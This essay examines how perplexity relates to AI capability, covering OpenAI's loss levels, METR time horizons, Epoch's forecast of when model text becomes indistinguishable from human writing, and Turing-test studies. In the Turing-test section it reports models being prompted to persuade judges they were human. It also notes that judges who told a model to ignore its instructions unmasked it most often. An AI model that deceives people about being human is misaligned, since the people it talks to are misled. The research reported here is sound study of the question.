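In the 2021 dispute about smooth loss and sudden abilities, Branwen said that perplexity could reveal only the arrival of human-level AI, not the levels before it. If "human level" means predicting text as well as people do, the measured results contradict him, because models passed that level with very little general ability. If it means some lower perplexity at which a model can do whatever people can, such a level may well exist, but nobody can locate it in advance.

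New evidence about the levels in between came in November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of its base models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that all developers should report perplexity. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The test text is held-out code from the company's own codebase. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) report these levels, to which the table adds the perplexity if the logarithms are natural:

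| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, which could make good use of written reasoning |
| below 0.8 | below 2.23 | major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | a model that solved open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | further major abilities, not yet known |

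Small differences in loss seem to go with large differences in ability, as Branwen argued. GPT-4's perplexity was only about 8% lower than GPT-3.5's, and the perplexity of the model that solved open problems was about another 14% lower.

The figures also support Branwen's claim that loss can't show which ability will come next. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

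Still, a fall of this size is informative. Someone who knows that earlier falls this large brought important new abilities has reason to prepare for more, even without knowing which ones. Another developer could measure its own models on the same code and compare them with OpenAI's. The comparison would be rough, because the training data would differ and because, as OpenAI's post acknowledges, perplexity leaves out what a model gains by reasoning before it answers.

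These levels don't show where people would fall on the scale. Nobody has published a human perplexity for OpenAI's code, and a value near 2 on code isn't comparable with perplexities on web pages or news, because code is much easier to predict than ordinary prose.

### Ability after the human predictor level

METR's time horizons show how far models' abilities have advanced since they passed people at predicting text. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives the value for GPT-4, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the one for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, presents newer results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a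 work week.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

Models of GPT-2's kind were already close to or better than people at predicting text. GPT-4's horizon was about 100 times as long as GPT-2's, and Claude Mythos Preview's is at least 270 times as long as GPT-4's. Models therefore reached roughly human-level prediction near the start of this growth.

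Equal multiples of time horizon don't represent equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's time horizon is near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so the first tenfold gain after it was probably easy.

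METR's tasks also tend to have answers that a program can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest.

METR's update found a similar weakness in work that requires judgment. Its researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kokotajlo was therefore partly right to expect that even GPT-6 would have blind spots, but a model that can do a week of expert software work is far more capable than he feared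 a superhuman predictor might be.

Better prediction explains only part of the growth. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models do when they must answer without writing out any reasoning. On 43 benchmarks, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 were right half the time on questions that take people roughly three minutes. This time horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019, while Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for METR's measure. The tasks differ, so the two horizons aren't directly comparable. But the difference in growth rates suggests much of the recent progress comes from letting models reason at length and use tools, and from training them to do both well.

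Before 2026, OpenAI's models seem to have become much more capable while improving only slightly at predicting text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to OpenAI's published losses and found that log-perplexity fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that rate, it would have fallen by about 0.05 between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Over the same period, METR's time horizon for OpenAI's best model rose from 3.5 minutes to 214, or somewhat less after a later correction. Log-perplexity has since begun falling about seven times faster, at 0.156 a year, so better prediction may contribute more to capability from now on.

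### Interpretability

Models that predict text better than people must use information about it that people lack or don't use. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that researchers in interpretability, the study of how a network works inside, should expect a language model to contain more knowledge of the text than they have themselves.

Much of this work consists of finding a part of the network that responds to certain tokens and working out what those tokens have in common. Suppose one part responds to a combination of spelling and punctuation typical of a particular news agency. A researcher who has never noticed the combination may see only unrelated words. The researcher might dismiss the response as noise, or give it a plausible but wrong label, such as "politics", because the agency mostly covers politics.

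Shlegeris and colleagues connect this with a 2019 account of interpretability researcher Chris Olah's views, which suggested that models may get easier to interpret as they approach human level and then harder as they pass it. Since small models are already superhuman at predicting text, interpretability researchers can't assume that the harder stage is still ahead.

A model can predict text better than people without using concepts beyond human understanding. Much of GPT-2-large's advantage could come from remembering thousands of simple regularities, each of which a person would understand once someone pointed it out. The difficulty for researchers would then be noticing the regularities and checking them against enough text. A model that predicted the next token using mathematics nobody had yet discovered would be harder to explain, because pointing to the relevant text wouldn't be enough.

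## Text that a judge cannot tell from human writing

Some forecasters have chosen a target perplexity and estimated when models would reach it. In 2020 Gwern Branwen did this using his estimate that matching people would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. The compute of the largest training runs was doubling about every 3.4 months, and at that pace a run of this size would come in 2027, which he thought a little unlikely. With the corrected factor of about 40,000, the same calculation would have given about 2025. He also calculated that if the cost of a given level of performance halved every 16 months, the cost of matching people would fall from about $10 trillion in 2020 to $1 billion in 2038.

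In 2021 Matthew Barnett fitted straight lines to the best published results on several standard test sets. He calculated when each line would reach 0.6 bits per character, Shannon's lower bound on the entropy of English. The median date was June 2022 and the mean was December 2024. The dates varied widely across test sets, with some lines reaching the threshold within a year and one in 2034. Setting the threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 bits changed the result by a few years at most.

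Barnett called this human-level language modelling, though he knew that a model with no excess loss would be superhuman at prediction. In 2023 he raised a more serious objection to his own method. A straight line eventually reaches any value, even zero, but in the Chinchilla formula the loss only approaches the irreducible loss E as models and datasets grow. If E is the entropy of text and also the target, reaching it takes infinite compute. A usable target has to be slightly above E, and the forecaster needs a reason for the value chosen.

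### From excess loss to length of text

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, a report for Epoch AI, derived the value from the amount of text a judge must read to tell a model's writing from a person's. The judge in their derivation knows both distributions, p for human text and q for the model's text, and starts with even odds. Each token multiplies the odds that a person wrote the text by the ratio of its two probabilities. In logarithms, the ratios add up:

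log-odds of a human writer = Σ ln [p(token) / q(token)]

If a person would write a token with probability 0.02 and the model would write it with probability 0.01, that token adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of a human author. Tokens that the model is more likely to write than a person lower the ratio. When a person wrote the text, the ratio rises by an average of KL(p‖q) per token, where p is the human distribution and q is the model's. This is also the model's excess loss per token.

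Suppose the judge stops on reaching 90% confidence in either answer. This means odds of 9 to 1, or a total of ln 9 = 2.20 nats in one direction or the other. A judge whose confidence is accurate will be wrong one time in ten, so the average total at the end is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats in the right direction. By a theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald, this average equals the average number of tokens times the average step. Therefore

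tokens needed ≈ 1.76 / excess loss

Halving the excess loss doubles the length of text the judge needs. For 99% confidence, the 1.76 becomes 4.50.

No human judge knows these probabilities, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the judge's evidence by a slowdown factor. A judge with a factor of 50 needs 50 times as much text. The average length is the same if the judge instead notices only one piece of evidence in 50. They call this length the model's k-performance. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, the program's k-performance is 250. Most games end sooner than that, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster, or better.

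The Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, its finite size adds 0.083 nats per token to its loss and its finite training data adds 0.163, for a total excess of about 0.25. An ideal judge would need about 7 tokens to tell its text from human writing, and a judge 50 times slower would need about 350, or roughly a page.

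### Uncertain constants, uncertain forecasts

Those constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart and fitted the formula again. The team, which included Barnett, found two errors. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and their fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. The corrections change the estimates for Chinchilla as follows:

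| Constants | E | Excess loss | Tokens, ideal judge | Tokens, judge 50 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.69 | 0.25 | 7 | 350 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.23 | 8 | 380 |
| Refitted | 1.82 | 0.16 | 11 | 550 |

All three sets give Chinchilla nearly the same total loss, between 1.92 and 1.97 nats per token. They differ in how much of that loss is irreducible (E), and the judge's reading time depends entirely on that split. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data is robust. But the rule doesn't depend on E, so it can be right even if E is wrong. The usual fitting procedure also tries a grid of starting values, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that the grid's limits and spacing are entirely heuristic.

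Barnett and Besiroglu used the method to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society as a whole. They estimated the slowdown factor and the length of text over which a model must pass as human by averaging guesses from Epoch's staff. The 15th to 85th percentile ranges were about 10 to 289 for the slowdown factor and about 3,129 to 141,714 tokens for the length, or from a brief scientific paper to a book.

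The midpoints of these ranges are a slowdown of about 53 and a length of about 21,000 tokens. To meet both, a model must reduce its excess loss to about 0.0045 nats per token, or 1/55 of Chinchilla's. Under the original scaling law, this takes about 10^35 FLOP (floating-point operations), whereas Chinchilla used about 6 × 10^23. If the two guesses are independent, there is a 70% chance that the required compute is between 10^28 and 10^42 FLOP. Barnett's central estimate was 10^30 to 10^35, with 10^40 as a reasonable upper limit.

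The range is wide because excess loss falls very slowly with compute. Halving it takes about 90 times as much compute, so any error in the target becomes a much larger error in the compute estimate. The refitted constants alone lower the central figure to about 3 × 10^32. Barnett and Besiroglu criticised an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, based on comparisons with biology, for spreading over more than 20 orders of magnitude, but the middle 90% of their own distribution covers about 23. They argue that experiments could narrow their range, for example by measuring the slowdown factor or by checking whether the method gives sensible answers for chess and Go.

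### Passing as human and being competent

The forecast depends on the premise that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model were worse than people at something that shows in its text, a judge could use the weakness to identify it. For example, if nobody can tell a model's large software projects from those on GitHub, even by checking whether they compile, the model must be able to program, at least in a functional sense. But competence does not require indistinguishability, since a Go program can play far better than any person and still be easy to recognise by its moves. The compute needed to pass as human is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for competence, and perhaps a very loose one.

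The premise is convincing for an ideal judge and a model with no excess loss, but the slowdown factor weakens it. A judge who misses 98% of the evidence may miss the errors that matter, such as a false step in a well-written proof. Assuming a less perceptive judge also makes transformative AI look closer, although it doesn't change what any model can do. For a text of 21,000 tokens, raising the slowdown factor from 10 to 289 lowers the required compute from about 10^40 to about 10^30 FLOP.

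Some competence doesn't show in the text. Barnett used the example of scientific research, which he treated as entirely a matter of writing good papers. A perfect imitator of papers could report plausible results from experiments that nobody ran, and a judge who sees only the text would have no reason to object. Predicting the actual results, as Yudkowsky described, is much harder than writing believable ones. A commenter added that most science requires looking at the world. Barnett agreed and said his aim was to predict when models could reason reliably over long texts. He too questioned the assumption that transformative AI would follow.

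Another commenter doubted that the length of the finished text is the right measure. An equation that describes part of nature may be very short, but finding it can take a long chain of thought. A model could write a paper-length text that a judge cannot tell from human writing and still be unable to do the reasoning that leads to such a paper.

Human text also contains many failed attempts. Barnett noted in 2021 that if someone asks a language model to continue a text that promises a proof of P = NP, a famous open problem in computer science, the most likely continuation is a crank's attempt or a hoax, even if a real proof exists. A careful prompt can steer the model towards text by better writers, but if a judge cannot tell the model's text from human writing, that guarantees only that the model is as competent as the writers it imitates.

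### Web text as the standard

One critic of the Epoch forecast also objected that E in the scaling law need not equal the entropy of human text. Barnett replied that it should if the range of possible models is wide enough, but conceded that it probably doesn't for real models. If E is even 0.05 nats per token above the entropy, an ideal judge never needs more than about 35 tokens to tell a model's text from human writing, however large the model. A judge 50 times slower never needs more than about 1,800, so no amount of compute would raise the number to 21,000.

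A separate problem is that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to general text, which includes spam as well as scientific papers. Developers have probably already trained on all the papers they can get, so further data may lower the average loss without improving scientific ability. The forecast requires the excess loss on scientific papers, and Barnett said he had no scaling data for them. He was less worried by the objection that an important new paper goes beyond everything written before and so isn't a sample from the existing distribution. He replied that models such as GPT-3.5 could already write original poems, so learning from existing text doesn't restrict a model to repeating it.

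The derivation also treats language as stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that its statistics don't change over time and that one long enough text represents all the others. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that this is an approximation. A commenter thought the assumption probably makes the forecast too early, since what people write depends on events outside the text. For example, a news report may refer to yesterday's election, and a judge who knows the result can spot a model-written report that gets it wrong.

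### Judges who read the model's text

A model's loss on held-out text gives KL(p‖q), the rate at which evidence builds up when the judge reads text written by a person. When the model wrote the text, the rate is KL(q‖p). Barnett and Besiroglu derive a formula for each case, but the scaling law gives only the first rate. The two rates are nearly equal when the differences between the model and people are small and evenly spread. For example, if people choose each of two words half the time and a model chooses them 55% and 45% of the time, the rates are 0.00503 and 0.00501 nats.

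Suppose a model copies human probabilities exactly, except that it gives a total probability of 0.001 to tokens that no person would write at that point. Its excess loss is −ln 0.999, or 0.001 nats per token, so the formula gives about 1,760 tokens. The other rate is infinite, because the model sometimes writes tokens to which p gives zero probability, and with that rate the formula gives zero tokens. Neither answer is right for a judge reading the model's text. The judge sees nothing suspicious until the first impossible token, which proves that a model wrote the text. In 11% of cases no such token has appeared after about 2,200 tokens, and the judge wrongly decides that the writer is human. On average the judge stops after about 890 tokens.

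Using the wrong rate therefore leads to an error of only a factor of two for an ideal judge, but the error can be far larger for a real one. With a slowdown of 50, the formula gives 88,000 tokens, but a reader would probably catch the model after about 1,000, because noticing a bracket in the middle of a word takes no special skill. One such token in every thousand is also enough to spoil a long program or proof, so this model isn't competent at either, even though its perplexity is only 0.1% above the lowest possible.

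Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, noted that the derivation assumes judges stop with their confidence close to the threshold, and that this assumption fails if a model's output is nearly perfect apart from rare, clear giveaways, such as the badly drawn hands in some AI images.

Sempere was also irritated by the slowdown factor, because judges who knew they updated too slowly could correct for it. He suspected that people also misread evidence, taking signs of a machine for signs of a person. Misreading changes the prediction considerably. If each token carries little evidence and a judge misreads 49% of it, the running total still moves toward the correct verdict on average, but 50 times more slowly than an ideal judge's. But random ups and downs carry it to one threshold or the other after only about 40% more tokens than an ideal judge needs,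 and the verdict is right about 51% of the time.

He still found the approach elegant and recommended publication. He mainly asked Barnett and Besiroglu to describe the result more clearly as an upper bound on compute that depends on scaling laws continuing and the other assumptions holding.

### The cost of a convincing paper

Yuxi Liu's *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (2024) used the same theory to argue that simply scaling up GPT models would never be affordable. Liu first estimated the slowdown factor from *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Each side wrote about 30 to 50 tokens, and players guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time. Liu converted these success rates into log-odds and divided by the number of tokens, which gave 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token. An ideal judge would get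 0.14 nats per token from GPT-4, if the model followed the Chinchilla law and took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Dividing this rate by the players' rate suggests a slowdown factor of 5 to 14.

With a slowdown of 10, GPT-4 should pass as human for about 170 tokens, or 150 words. A scientific paper of 4,000 words is 27 times as long, which by the same law takes about 2 billion times the compute. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, a model that could write convincing papers would cost $2 × 10^16, or about 200 years of world GDP. Liu concluded that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will come from something other than scaling up GPT, such as better data or a better design.

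The estimate of 200 years of world GDP depends heavily on its inputs. A slowdown of 50, close to the midpoint of Epoch's guesses, would lower the cost to about $600 billion. With Epoch's refitted constants, published four months after Liu's essay, the cost is about one year of world GDP if the slowdown stays at 10, or about ten years if the slowdown is re-estimated from the same game. The game also used several different bots, so GPT-4's estimated loss describes only some of them. Liu's qualitative conclusion has held up better than the number, in that developers have since relied heavily on post-training and written reasoning as well as on larger training runs.

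### Five minutes of conversation

Turing tests are a rough check on the theory, because they measure how well judges tell models from people. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) reported that online judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, and correctly identified real people in 66%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) reported 54% and 67% for five-minute conversations.

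Judges in those tests talked to one partner at a time. In March 2025, Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, published results from a design closer to Turing's own, in which the judge chats with a person and a program side by side and must pick the person. A program that judges can't tell from a person would win half the time. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the peer-reviewed version, adds a test with 15-minute conversations. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, gives the results of the longer test:

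| System | Prompt | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | |
| GPT-5 | persona | | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | minimal | 38% | |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 36% | |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | none | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 21% | |

The minimal prompt contained an instruction to convince the judge that the model was human, along with recent news and other background that human players would know. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, and to keep replies very short.

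The five-minute conversations had a median of 8 messages, so a judge typically saw about four replies from the model, or 40 tokens if the replies averaged 10 tokens each. At Chinchilla's excess loss, 40 tokens give an ideal judge about 10 nats of evidence, or odds of 22,000 to 1.

Epoch's two descriptions of a human judge no longer give the same result in games this short. If the evidence is divided by 50, a slow judge is less confident, but the evidence still favours the same answer, so a slow judge who has to choose would still nearly always be right. If the judge instead notices only one token in 50, they would probably have seen at most one useful token and would do only somewhat better than guessing. In that case, even a model whose loss is far above the entropy of text could win nearly half the games.

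Neither description can explain why GPT-4.5 with a persona won 73% of games. A perfect copy of human conversation would win 50%, and a judge who follows the evidence, however slowly, should do no worse than chance. The judges must have consistently mistaken some of GPT-4.5's habits for signs of a person. Someone who reversed all their verdicts would have picked the human 73% of the time, so the model was distinguishable from people in the theory's sense.

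Perplexity doesn't explain the ranking either. GPT-4.5 has the same parameters with either prompt, and so the same perplexity on any held-out text, but the persona prompt doubled its win rate. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a simple rule-based program. These language models had all been post-trained, which tends to raise perplexity on ordinary text, so a scaling law for base models can't predict their excess loss in a conversation. The judges also chose what to ask, whereas the judge in the theory only reads. Judges who typed nonsense or told the model to ignore its instructions were right most often, though few tried either.

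If the theory is right, judges should do better with more text, and there is weak evidence that they did. Judges recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid participants, chose LLaMa over the human in 65% of five-minute games and in 56% of games in the 15-minute test. The drop may be due to chance, since each figure comes from a small number of games. Even the longer conversations had a median of 22 messages, far less text than the 3,000 to 140,000 tokens in Epoch's forecast.

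The results fit the premise that passing as human implies competence, but only competence at what the judges tested. In the five-minute games, judges made small talk 61% of the time and tested knowledge or reasoning 12% of the time. Benjamin Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Johnson reports for the University of California that four other UC San Diego scholars argue that current models already have general intelligence, but place Turing-test conversation in the lowest of three tiers of evidence.

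A better test of the theory would use a base model and long passages. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time until they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it, and rewarding them for speed and accurate confidence. Comparing their speed with an ideal judge's would show whether the slowdown factor is the same for different models. Liu objected that nobody can calculate how an ideal judge would do, because the true probability of a human passage is unknown. He suggested having people tell two language models apart instead. The experimenter would then know both distributions exactly, but people may be faster or slower at telling two models apart than at telling a model from a person.
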